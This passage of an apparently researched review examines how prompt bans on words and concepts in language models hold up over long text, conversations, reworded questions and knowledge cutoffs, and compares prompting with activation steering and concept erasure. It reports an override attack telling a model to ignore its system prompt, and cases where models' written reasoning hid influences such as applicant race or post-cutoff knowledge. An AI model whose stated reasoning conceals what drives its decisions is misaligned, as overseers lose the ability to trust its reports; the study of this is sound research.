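0.56³ ≈ 0.18

Models that succeed 98% of the time must encounter few such places, avoid them in advance, or be much better at suppression than Qwen. Vasileva's results don't distinguish between these possibilities.

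Bans on a letter were much harder to follow, with a 47% success rate when the ban was the only rule. About 71% of the violations came in the first fifth of the text. Vasileva takes this as a sign that the model runs into the letter at the start rather than losing track of the rule later. However, a model that ignored the ban would also use a common letter within a few words, so we can't infer much about the cause from early failures.

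In the game of Taboo, the forbidden words are the most natural ones for the description, so the pressure to use them is higher. Candussio and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, gave valid descriptions for 72.2% of the cards without step-by-step reasoning and 97.4% with it. Reasoning probably lets the model try out and reject words before it writes the answer, so it would depend less on a correction in the last few layers.

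In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning before answering lowered performance for 13 of 14 models on a benchmark of simple, checkable instructions, though it tended to help with some rules, including those about particular words. After reasoning, the models' attention to the rules was generally lower while they wrote their answers. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that attention to the rules was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, but they counted wrong solutions as failures, not broken rules. High attention to an instruction therefore doesn't reliably indicate success or failure, and each kind of failure needs its own comparison with successes.

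Longer text also shows how narrowly a ban can apply. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined an AI companion whose prompt forbade poetic language and listed specific words. Per character, the listed words were 9 to 15 times rarer in the companion's text with the ban than without it. Under the ban, sensory words that the prompt hadn't listed were still about twice as common in the companion's text as in the human participants' messages. This is consistent with a ban that works mainly on the words it names, but the comparison with humans can't show whether the ban also reduced the unlisted words.

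Rana's method could be adapted to answers like these. At each token, a researcher could delete the ban from the prompt, keep the text written so far, and measure how likely the forbidden word becomes. The ban is needed at the points where the word becomes likely. Comparing the layers at those points would show whether the correction still comes at the end of the network or the model has already steered the sentence away from the word.

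## Does the concept come back under rewording, related questions or long text?

A model can keep a forbidden word out of its first reply and still use it twenty messages later, or when someone asks about the same thing in other words. The ban may lose influence as the conversation grows, or it may never have covered the new wording, since a ban on "goblins" doesn't include the French "gobelins". The concept may also have been active throughout, influencing the answers without being named.

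Restating the ban should help if it has lost influence, but a ban that never covered the new wording needs to be extended instead. If the concept was active throughout, earlier answers should already contain traces of it. Most of the evidence comes from what models write or the probabilities they give to words, so it concerns whether a concept affects the answer. Only a little of it measures whether the concept is temporarily present in the activations. Prompts don't change the knowledge stored in the weights, so that knowledge always remains available.

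### When other text follows the ban

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues tested what happens when other text separates a ban from the answer. They built ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 templated prompts that each give a topic, forbid a word and add distracting text. In a prompt for writing about farm animals, the ban is "Do not mention sheep" and the distracting text is "Cows and pigs are often raised for food." The distracting text is up to 1,024 tokens long and is either related to the topic, grammatical but nearly empty of content, or a repetition of the surrounding text.

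The researchers measured the forbidden word's probability after the distracting text in nine open models, from GPT-2 Small to GPT-OSS-20B. Their main measure of rebound is

Δ(ℓ) = log₂ p(ℓ) − average of log₂ p after the longest distractors

where p(ℓ) is the word's probability after a distractor of relative length ℓ, and "longest" means the top 5%. Each unit, or bit, stands for a doubling of the probability. They treat a positive value as ironic rebound, on the assumption that the ban has mostly worn off after the longest distractors.

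In the detailed results, the forbidden word was most likely near the ban and became less likely as more text followed, although their abstract reports that rebound appears immediately after the ban and intensifies with longer distractors. In eight of the nine models, rebound had fallen to half its peak by the 23rd percentile of distractor length or earlier, for every kind of distractor. Rebound also has to approach zero at the longest lengths, because those lengths are the baseline.

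Even the early peak doesn't show that the ban backfired. Suppose "sheep" has a probability of 1 in 1,000 soon after the ban and 1 in 16,000 after a long distractor. The measure gives log₂ 16 = 4 bits of rebound. But if the word's probability would have been 1 in 100 without the ban, the ban has made it ten times less likely. Mann and colleagues also define a score that compares the same text with and without the ban, which would show whether the ban backfired, but their main results use the long-text baseline. A recent mention can also raise a word's probability without any ban. The tenfold to hundredfold increases in the contextual entrainment study would amount to 3.3 to 6.6 bits.

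Text related to the topic produced the strongest rebound overall. This result is also hard to interpret, because a passage about cows and pigs makes "sheep" more likely whether or not the word is forbidden. Five of the nine models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, are base models that were not trained to follow instructions. GPT-OSS-20B, which was, showed little rebound or even the reverse. The researchers treat it as an outlier, but it may be a better guide to current chat models than the other eight.

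To look for a mechanism, they switched off the attention heads of Llama-3-8B-Instruct one at a time and measured how the forbidden word's score changed. About 27% of the heads raised the score, 30% lowered it and the rest had almost no effect. A few changed it by as much as 4 logits, enough to multiply the word's odds by about 55. Typically, 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

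The researchers describe early layers that suppress the word and middle layers that partly undo the suppression. This description is slightly too simple, because the strongest suppressing heads were also in the middle, around layers 8 to 13, and overlapped with the strongest amplifying heads in layers 12 to 17. The amplifying heads might also respond to any recently mentioned word, forbidden or not. One could easily check this by comparing them with the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B.

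### Instructions over a long conversation

In a conversation, unlike in a block of distracting text, the model's own replies become part of what it reads. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied this by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the answer still followed the system prompt.

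Across 200 such conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its instructions, a failure called instruction drift. GPT-3.5 drifted too. The LLaMA model also began to follow the other chatbot's instructions, which it had never been given, presumably by imitating the other chatbot's messages.

Li and colleagues suspected that attention was responsible. For a smaller LLaMA2 model, they added up the attention that one head gave to the system prompt:

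π(t) = sum of the attention from token t to every token of the system prompt

The share of the head's attention going to the system prompt stayed nearly constant within each reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all the text so far, the share would have declined smoothly, with a 50-token prompt receiving 50% at token 100 and 5% at token 1,000. The researchers point out that this pattern shows only that falling attention and drift occur together. They also found that boosting attention to the system prompt helped the model keep to it, which is some evidence of a causal link. But these models are old, and many of the instructions were requirements rather than bans.

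Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested bans on newer models. A model helped to debug a website and read a document with eight formatting rules near the start. Between turn 5 and turn 25, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked whether it followed the rules. These are the results for two of the bans in ordinary conversations, with about 30 trials per cell:

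| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 | Never write "however", lowest rate at any turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% | 33% | 20% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% | 27% | 10% | 90% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% | 60% | 63% | 97% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The results are more mixed than the title, which suggests that bans decay in general while requirements persist. The bullet-point ban collapsed in two models, fluctuated in a third and held in the fourth. The ban on "however", the only single-word ban and so the closest to a ban on "goblin", hardly weakened in any of them. But the experiment has no version without the rules, so we don't know how often the reports would have used "however" anyway. Requirements didn't always persist either. Qwen ended its reports with a required tag in less than half of the trials at every turn.

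Gamage attributes the decline in compliance to accumulated text drawing attention away from the rules. The model could also be copying its earlier replies, since a list with bullet points stays in the conversation as an example for later ones. Copying would also help the model keep using a required phrase, because each reply that includes the phrase makes the next one more likely to include it. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate these explanations. Replacing every earlier reply with one that obeys the rules would remove the bad examples, so any remaining decline would have another cause.

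Models don't always drift from their instructions in long conversations. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o kept all 12 tracked facts correct through at least 140 turns of distracting conversation, and that none of the tested models gradually lost its instructions. But most of that test involved recalling facts, and a model can recall an instruction without following it.

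Kruthof (2026) measured recall and compliance separately in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*. Seven models developed research proposals over six turns under fixed limits and lists of forbidden moves, while the user made requests such as "Make it more novel". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the model to restate the rules. After correcting for cut-off answers from one model, Kruthof found that every model passed the recall test in every conversation with such requests. Yet in many of these conversations, the final proposal stretched or broke at least one rule.

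How often this happened depended heavily on which model judged the proposals. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, the rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-5.4 as judge, it ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%. Most of the failures Opus found were mild, with a rule stretched rather than plainly broken. The models could still repeat the rules, so a ban can lose influence over what a model writes even when the model can still access it.

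### Does a probe still measure the same thing?

Researchers could look for a returning concept by applying a probe at each turn. This assumes that a direction in the activations has the same meaning at turn 20 as at turn 1, and Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a case where it doesn't. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to tell true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, then

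margin = sum over questions of [φ(q, true answer) − φ(q, false answer)]

A positive margin means the probe tends to separate true answers from false ones correctly. Telling the model it was "opposite day" and giving it a few examples made the margin negative. The researchers then added opposite-day prompts to the training data so that the probe would no longer depend on which answer the model was supposed to give.

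The new probe still reversed during some conversations. After a role-play in which the model praised the spiritual power of chakras and declared itself a god, the probe rated false answers about chakras as truer than true ones, though it still worked on basic science questions. When the model played both sides of an argument about whether it was conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth as it changed roles. Stories presented as science fiction had much less effect.

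Lampinen and colleagues tested factuality and ethics, not forbidden concepts. A goblin probe might be more stable, because the role a model is playing affects which statements count as true but probably doesn't affect what counts as a goblin. Still, if the probe's score fell from 0.6 to 0.2 over a long chat, the concept could have faded or its representation could have moved away from the probe's direction. Researchers could check by adding a passage that openly mentions goblins late in the same chat. If the probe scores that passage as highly as it would at the start, a low score elsewhere is more credible. Researchers who steer a model face the same problem, since the study found that adding a direction could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation.

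### Questions that only depend on the forbidden knowledge

An instruction to ignore everything after a certain date forbids knowledge without naming any of it, so the instruction's own words can't be what brings the knowledge to mind. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested these prompted knowledge cutoffs on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B with three kinds of question:

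| Kind of question | Number | Example | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct fact | 675 | Who is the US president? (cutoff in 2022) | 82.5% |
| Changed meaning | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff around 2010) | 70.0% |
| Indirect consequence | 689 | When were the Tokyo Olympics? (cutoff in 2018) | 19.2% |

In the last example, the right answer under the cutoff is 2020, because the pandemic that moved the games to 2021 came later. The question doesn't mention the pandemic. The model succeeded on a direct or indirect question if the cutoff made it switch to the earlier answer.

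The 19.2% could mean that knowledge of the pandemic still affects the answer, or that the model doesn't work out what someone in 2018 would have expected. Results from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, support the second explanation. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 72% of the indirect questions and OpenAI's o3 on 48%, compared with 15% for DeepSeek-V3 and 14% for GPT-4o.

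The low figure for GPT-4o is also in doubt. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same prompt on a subset of the same questions, keeping only those that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff. GPT-4o succeeded on 56.7% of them. Filtering alone could explain the increase only if it removed about three quarters of the questions and GPT-4o had failed on all of those, so other differences in the setup may also have mattered.

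Asai and colleagues raised GPT-4o's success rate to 77.2% by having it restate its cutoff in one short sentence before answering. Adding "Let's think step by step" instead halved its success rate to 28.6%. They suspect that open-ended reasoning brings up events after the cutoff, and the model then returns to its usual answer. This makes it harder to attribute the reasoning models' advantage to extra thinking alone, and their training may also matter.

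Models can fail often even on direct questions. Asai and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs up to nine years before the event. The basic prompt produced the correct answer, "No", 72% of the time on average. Restating the cutoff and then recalling relevant facts from before it raised this to about 90%.

A multiple-choice answer can hide a smaller influence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 yes-or-no forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events had happened before the end of every model's training data, and the rest had happened after it. Each model gave a probability p, which the researchers scored by

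Brier score = (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If the instruction worked perfectly, and the two sets of questions were equally hard, a model would score the same on both. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap. It closed 91% in business but 33% in politics, perhaps because elections and wars receive so much coverage in the training data.

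The later questions might have been harder, so Li and colleagues compared two models on events from the last three months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data included that period, scored 0.136 (lower is better), while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September, scored 0.204. On events that neither had seen, DeepSeek scored slightly worse than GPT-5.1 (0.23 against 0.21), so better forecasting skill alone doesn't explain its earlier lead. The comparison involves only two models, but it is fairly good evidence that forbidden knowledge improved the forecasts.

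The models' written reasoning showed almost no sign of this. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning under the cutoff, about 98% of the reasoning passed a check for references to later events. Reasoning models passed slightly more often than the others, but their remaining gap was larger, at 0.097 compared with 0.067. Reasoning models did better in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, but the two results may be compatible, because a model can switch to the expected multiple-choice answer while knowledge from after the cutoff still shifts its probabilities by a few points.

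### Other words and other languages

Rewording has been tested less than related questions or long text. There seems to be no published experiment that bans a concept in a prompt, brings it up through a synonym, a description or another language, and compares the results with the same requests made without the ban. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, used reworded questions and seven other languages, but only on models that had been fine-tuned to unlearn facts.

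The bans in *Forbidden Facts* extended to close variants of a word, but the AI companion still used many sensory words that its prompt hadn't listed. In the Taboo experiments of Candussio and colleagues, the prompt banned the listed Italian words and any word with the same root. With reasoning switched on, gpt-oss-20b never used a listed word, and its few violations were all related forms. A ban may therefore work less well on variants than on listed words, even when it explicitly covers both.

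To test whether a ban also covers a new wording, researchers need to measure the original and new wordings, each with and without the ban. Suppose a ban written in English lowers the chance of "goblin" in an English story from 40% to 2%, but lowers the chance of "gobelin" in a French story only from 40% to 35%. The ban works much better in English than in French. A researcher who measured only the banned conditions might see the 35% and conclude that suppression had made the concept come back, when the ban had hardly affected the French word.

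### Which cause is it?

Lost influence is the most likely explanation for the decline in the debugging conversations. Poor coverage can't explain it, because a bullet point breaks the same rule at turn 5 and turn 25, but copying earlier violations could produce much of the same pattern. Restating the rule helps to test whether copying is responsible. In an example from *Drift No More?* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B exceeded a word limit on its second and third turns and complied again as soon as a reminder restated the original rules. The earlier violations were still in the conversation, so they can't have been enough to cause a violation on their own. In Kruthof's experiment, however, having the models review the rules partway through reduced failures in some models but not in others.

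*Simulated Ignorance Fails* gives stronger evidence that the knowledge stays active throughout. There is no long conversation to weaken the instruction, and a cutoff date covers every later event, however a question describes it. But the models may be unable to tell which facts fall after the cutoff, since Gao and colleagues note that some training text has no date. In that case, the models would fail to apply the instruction to some facts, even though its wording covers them all.

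The secret-word stories have neither problem, because the prompt names the word and forbids any hint of it. Holtzman and West also tried a distraction much like Wegner's red Volkswagen, telling the model to focus on a second word instead. For Llama 4, the guesser's accuracy on the secret word fell from 79% to 51%, about the level of chance, while its accuracy on the second word was 71%. Moving the secret word from the system prompt to the user's message made the stories of all five main models easier to match to it. For DeepSeek V3.2, accuracy rose from 78% to 94%. So even when a concept influences an answer from the start, the strength of that influence depends on where the concept appears in the prompt and whether the prompt gives the model something else to focus on.

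None of these studies tracks a forbidden concept's activity up to the moment the concept returns. An experiment could copy a long conversation at several points and continue each copy with the ban unchanged, deleted or restated. The next message would prompt for the concept by its usual name, by another name or through a related question, and a probe validated at that point in the conversation would measure the concept's activity while the model answers. If deleting the ban no longer makes a difference late in the conversation but restating it does, the ban has lost its influence. If deleting the ban makes a difference when the message uses the usual name but not when it uses the other name, the ban never covered the other name. If the concept is active before any message prompts for it, removing that activity would show whether it had been affecting the earlier answers.

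## How does steering compare with a prompt?

A company that wanted its model to mention goblins less often could edit the model's activations while it writes, instead of changing the prompt. This method, called activation steering, targets the concept's temporary representation in the activations. Comparing answers with and without the edit tests whether that representation affects what the model writes.

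### Taking a direction out

The simplest edit subtracts a fixed amount of the concept vector v from the activation h at every token:

h′ = h − a v

The engineer chooses the strength a. Projection, the other common edit, measures how much of h lies along v and removes exactly that much. If v has length 1, the formula is

h′ = h − (v · h) v

Take h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). Then v · h = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and

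h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along v, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. Subtraction with a = 2 would have given the same answer here. But at a token where the component was already zero, projection would change nothing, while subtraction would make the component −2. Both edits also affect anything else that lies partly along v, such as a neighbouring concept.

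### Why the concept can come back

An edit at one layer changes the residual stream only at that point. Every later layer adds to the stream and may add more of v. If the next layer adds (0.3, 0.4) to the vector in the example, the component along v rises from 0 to 0.5.

Attention can bring the concept back from tokens the engineer didn't edit, such as the user's question. The edited vector may also hold related information in other directions (small, green, lives in a cave), which a later layer can use to reconstruct "goblin". In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, the few successful swaps outside the J-space all depended on later layers reactivating the concept in this way.

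### What LEACE guarantees

An engineer also has to choose which direction to remove. Removing the direction that one linear probe uses may leave the concept readable to a probe that uses a different direction. *LEACE* (2023) showed that every linear probe fails if and only if the activations with the concept and the activations without it have the same average.

A linear probe gives each activation a score w · h + b, so its average score for a group of activations depends only on the group's average activation. If two groups have the same average activation, they also get the same average score. Researchers normally train probes with convex losses, so spreading the scores around their average cannot lower the expected loss. In that case, a linear probe can do no better than ignore the activation and give a constant answer.

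Projecting out the difference between the two groups' averages already makes them equal. The method in the paper, least-squares concept erasure or LEACE, does so with the smallest possible average squared change to the activations:

h′ = h − W⁺ P W (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all the activations. W rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction that separates the two groups after this rescaling, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

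The guarantee has limits. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank examples well when both groups have the same average. Suppose activations without goblins always score 0 along some direction, while activations with goblins score 1 nine times out of ten and −9 the tenth time. Both groups average 0, so a probe trained in the usual way would find nothing. Yet if we pair one activation from each group, the goblin activation scores higher 90% of the time. The transformer's layers are also nonlinear, so they may be able to use information that a linear probe can't.

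The guarantee also covers only the layer that the engineer edits, and only text similar to that used to compute the averages. To cover later layers, *LEACE* proposes concept scrubbing, which applies the erasure at each layer in turn. Erasure at any layer requires activations labeled for whether the concept is present. Texts about goblins are easy to label, but an answer written under a ban is much harder, because whether the concept is present is the question at issue.

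### Is a prompt a kind of steering?

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, write the effect of a prompt in the same form as a steering edit. They let a model answer under an instruction, then run that same answer through the model with and without the instruction. The difference at token i of the answer is

Δᵢ = hᵢ(with the instruction) − hᵢ(without it)

By definition, adding Δᵢ to the activations from the second run reproduces those from the first, so in this sense every prompt is a kind of steering. It is more interesting to compare Δᵢ with the constant vector that engineers usually add at every token.

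Steering and prompting look quite different. When an instruction made Llama 3.2 3B sycophantic, its effect, Δᵢ, was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. It was consistently larger at sentence boundaries and at points where the answer could have become either sycophantic or not. The effect also varied across layers, some of which contributed almost nothing except at the first few tokens of the question.

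Heyman and Vandeputte then built an edit that varies in the same way:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ + α λ(hᵢ) v, with λ(hᵢ) = ReLU(w · hᵢ + b)

The strength of the steering edit varies by token. A function λ estimates it from each activation, and α sets the overall strength. The edit was trained to match the activations that the instruction produced. The methods were compared on three traits (evil, sycophancy and making things up) at the level of coherence that prompting achieved. With Llama 3.1 8B, a constant vector made from a difference of averages scored 30.2 out of 100 for expressing the trait. The varying edit scored 74.7 at a single layer and 96.4 at all layers, and the prompt scored 95.7.

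The all-layer edit also produced activations close to the prompt's. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, they were closer from layer 10 onwards than the activations produced by paraphrases of the prompt. This is good evidence that an instruction to adopt a trait works largely by adding one direction per layer, in amounts that vary by token.

For some formatting rules, an edit along a single direction could hardly reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations. Rules such as "Include two sections" are especially hard to reproduce because the edit can't represent the number. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested only instructions to produce something. A ban's effect could well vary even more from word to word, since most words of an answer about Python give a model no occasion to mention goblins.

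Their results include some evidence that later layers reshape an edit. A constant edit at one layer initially left the activations further from those produced by the prompt than making no edit did. In later layers, the activations moved closer to the prompted ones, and the effect of the edit began to show the same uneven pattern across tokens. This shows that the effect of an edit at one layer can look very different ten layers later. It doesn't show that a model would rebuild a concept after a projection removes it, because this edit added a trait.

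Steering can imitate a prompt more literally by changing only the prompt's own tokens, so that the effect reaches the answer through attention. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) edited only the first two and last two tokens of a request in tests on Gemma 2. For adding a concept, this worked slightly better than editing every token of the request and the answer. It also did less damage. Gemma 2 9B solved 93.0% of a set of arithmetic problems with no steering and 88.6% with a prompt that told it to include an unrelated concept. Steering every token towards the concept reduced accuracy to 8.6%, while steering only the four prompt tokens reduced it to 68.4%.

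### Prompts as evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, compare the two methods by their effect on answers. They treat a model as if it held a belief about whether some concept applies, such as whether it is playing a psychopath. In their account, steering changes the prior odds, and text in the prompt adds evidence:

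log odds = b + s + γ N^(1−α)

Here b is the model's starting point, s is a shift proportional to the strength of the steering, and N is the number of examples in the prompt. The constants γ and α describe how quickly the evidence accumulates; each new example usually counts for less than the one before.

Suppose b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. Without steering, the model needs 36 examples to reach even odds, since √36 = 6. Steering against the concept with s = −2 raises this to 64, and steering towards it with s = 2 lowers it to 16. On this account, no fixed amount of steering rules a concept out, because enough contrary text can outweigh it.

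The researchers tested the formula on Llama 3.1 8B with five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. They gave the model up to 128 yes-or-no questions with answers in character, then had it answer a new one. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's average probabilities on data the researchers had not used to fit the formula.

The fit is impressive, but it describes outputs, and two methods can shift the odds by the same amount through different internal changes. The prompts also contained worked examples rather than instructions, and a ban such as "Never talk about goblins" has no obvious N. The formula stops holding when the steering is too strong, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Even so, the formula suggests that we can usefully think of a ban as lowering the odds of a concept by an amount that other text can add to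 or cancel.

### Which suppresses a concept better?

In the largest direct comparison, *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested four Gemma models on hundreds of concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees". For each concept, they trained a steering vector on 72 pairs of answers, one containing the concept and one without it, then applied the vector with a negative strength. They compared this with a system prompt, written by GPT-4o mini, that told the model to avoid anything related to the concept.

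An ordinary request rarely gives a model any reason to mention apple trees, so a suppression test could be too easy. Wu and colleagues had another model rewrite the requests to draw the concept into the answer. An AI judge then scored each answer from 0 to 2 for avoiding the concept (A), following the request (R) and fluency (F), and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/A + 1/R + 1/F)

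Prompting had the highest score in every test:

| Model and edited layer | Prompt | Vector, standard training | Vector, RePS training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | 1.397 | 1.211 | 1.205 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 1.396 | 0.936 | 0.929 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 1.447 | 1.154 | 1.100 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 31 | 1.431 | 0.862 | 0.834 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | 1.297 | 0.912 | 1.035 |
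| Gemma 3 27B, layer 24 | 1.258 | 0.940 | 1.031 |

Standard training optimizes the vector only to make answers with the concept more likely when the vector is added. RePS, the researchers' own method, also trains the vector so that projecting it out makes ordinary answers more likely. This helped in the two larger models, but not enough to match the prompt.

The harmonic mean makes it hard to tell why steering did worse. If a model avoids the concept perfectly and writes fluently but scores only 0.5 out of 2 for following the request, its overall score is 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 2) = 1. A model that follows the request perfectly and writes fluently but scores 0.5 for avoiding the concept also gets 1. The vectors may therefore have failed to suppress the concepts, or suppressed them but damaged the answers. Following the request can also conflict with avoiding the concept, as when the request calls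 for apple trees. The comparison has no baseline without suppression, so the scores don't show how much either method achieved.

Steering worked better than a prompt when users tried to override the ban. The test used 20 simple rules like "include a telephone number in your response", and the user's message told the model to ignore its system prompt. Gemma 3 12B scored 0.427 with the ban before the user's message, 0.171 with the ban after it, and 0.870 with the RePS vector. The 27B model scored 0.275, 0.135 and 0.734, respectively. Wu and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better also follow the attack better.

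A user can attack a ban by telling the model to disregard it, but can't do this to the steering vector, because the vector isn't part of the text the model reads. The vector's advantage was smaller against a different attack, which filled the prompt with examples of broken rules. Against that attack, the vector clearly beat a ban placed before the user's message but only matched one placed after it.

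Steering may also be less suited to particular words than to broad themes. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) tested targets at three levels of detail, such as sounding enthusiastic, using celebratory emphasis, and including the word "hooray". On a scale from 0 to 4, prompts scored about 3 with Gemma 2 9B at every level. The score for a RePS vector fell from 2.94 for the broadest targets to 1.72 for the most specific, and the score for a vector made from a simple difference of averages fell from 2.76 to 0.07. These tests asked the model to add something to its answer, and getting a model to use a rare word is harder than getting it not to. Still, the results suggest that a vector might reduce whimsy in general more reliably than it would eliminate "goblin".

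### Telling, blocking and editing

The Taboo experiments of Candussio and colleagues compared a prompt with two other ways to keep forbidden words out of a description. One was to block tokens. Before Gemma 3 4B started to write, a program listed every token that might begin or continue a forbidden word and set its probability to zero. This is about as close as a method can get to changing only the outputs, since it leaves the computation behind each word alone and removes some of the options at the end. (The words already written do affect what the model computes next.)

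The other method edited the activations at layer 29 of 34. For each forbidden word, the researchers gave the model the Italian for "The forbidden word is" followed by the word, and picked the sparse-autoencoder feature that activated most strongly. They averaged the directions of the features for all the words on a card, then pushed the activations away from that average at every step. The prompt for this method didn't mention the forbidden words.

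| Method | Valid descriptions | Descriptions with a listed word | Target among another Gemma's top ten guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 34.0% | 52.1% | 24.7% |
| Ban in the prompt | 91.2% | 2.6% | 11.3% |
| Tokens blocked in advance | 98.5% | 0% | 17.5% |
| Activations edited | 55.7% | 31.4% | 21.1% |

Blocking kept out every forbidden word, and its only failures were descriptions that gave away the target. But it was very crude, removing an average of 469 tokens per card. On one card, where the forbidden phrase was "per la miseria", it removed 2,171, including ordinary Italian words for "for" and "the".

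Editing the activations helped much less than the prompt did, and some of its improvement over no ban may have come from the model switching language. People read a sample of the descriptions, and about 45% of those from the edited model switched language, often to English, French or Spanish. The percentages match 13 descriptions out of 29, so the exact rate is uncertain. A description in English is unlikely to contain a forbidden Italian word, so some of these descriptions probably counted as valid for that reason. The model never switched language when the ban was in the prompt.

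Descriptions from the edited model were relatively easy to guess. Candussio and colleagues suggest that the edit preserves the ideas connected with a word while discouraging the word itself. But 43% of those descriptions broke the rules by using a forbidden word or a related form. Forbidden words are on the card because they give the target away, so the violations may also explain why the descriptions were easy to guess. Comparing only valid descriptions would be a fairer test.

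This was also a weak version of steering. If the directions for a card's five forbidden words are at right angles to one another, averaging them leaves only a fifth of the push for each word. The edit also had the same strength at every token, relative to the length of the activation, while a real prompt's effect probably varies between tokens. A better-designed edit might work much better, so the result doesn't establish a general limit on steering.

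Engineers can combine steering with a prompt. Heyman and Vandeputte found that doing so usually improved compliance with formatting rules. In Gemma 2 9B, compliance rose from 85.7% with the prompt alone to 93.1% when they added their single-layer edit, with almost no loss of coherence. Some other combinations made the text noticeably less coherent.

### When the ban is on an influence

Steering had a clearer advantage in a study of hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models to decide which job applicants to interview. The résumés came in pairs that differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or white applicant, or a man or a woman. Every prompt contained one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of principles.

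In a simple version of the task, the instructions seemed to work, and interview rates differed by less than 2% in all four open models. When the prompt included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12%, always in favour of Black over white applicants and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2% to 11%. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed gaps of 6–9% when the prompt described Meta.

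For the internal edit, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of artificial examples to find a direction u for race and another for gender. They didn't set the component along u to zero, because early tests showed that this could leave Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers. Zero may be far outside the normal range for a direction. They moved the component to the midpoint between the two groups instead:

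h′ = h − (u · h − b) u

Here b is halfway between the two groups' average components along u. If the averages are 3 and 5, the edit sets every activation's component along u to 4. The researchers made this edit at every layer and token, so if a layer reintroduced a difference along u, the next edit removed it.

With the edit, the gaps in the four open models were typically below 1% and always below 2.5%. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, rather than a name. This is a strong test because the directions came from examples that signalled race in other ways. Most models lost little general knowledge. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Mistral Small 24B fell from 79.92% to 79.82%, while Gemma 3 12B, the worst affected, fell from 73.19% to 69.48%.

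The instructions against bias stayed in place throughout the study, so it compares a prompt with a prompt plus an edit. It doesn't show that the edit would have been enough without the instructions, but it provides good causal evidence that activity along these directions affected the decisions. The edit changed average acceptance rates by at most 1.8% in the settings that were already unbiased, so general disruption of the model is unlikely to explain the result.

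The task helps to explain why the prompt did so much worse here than in the tests of Wu and colleagues. A model can avoid apple trees mostly by controlling what it writes. The hiring instructions tell it not to let race or gender influence its decision, and that influence may never appear in the text. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, and its written reasoning never mentioned either one. The model would have obeyed an instruction not to mention race even while race affected its decisions.

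The edit gives every applicant the same component along u, but information about race may remain in the activations. Karvonen and Marks say they aimed to neutralise race's influence on decisions without necessarily erasing the underlying concepts. Their formula doesn't generally meet the condition in *LEACE*. They rescale the difference between the groups' averages to get u, so removing u can leave some of the original difference in other directions, where a new linear probe could find it.

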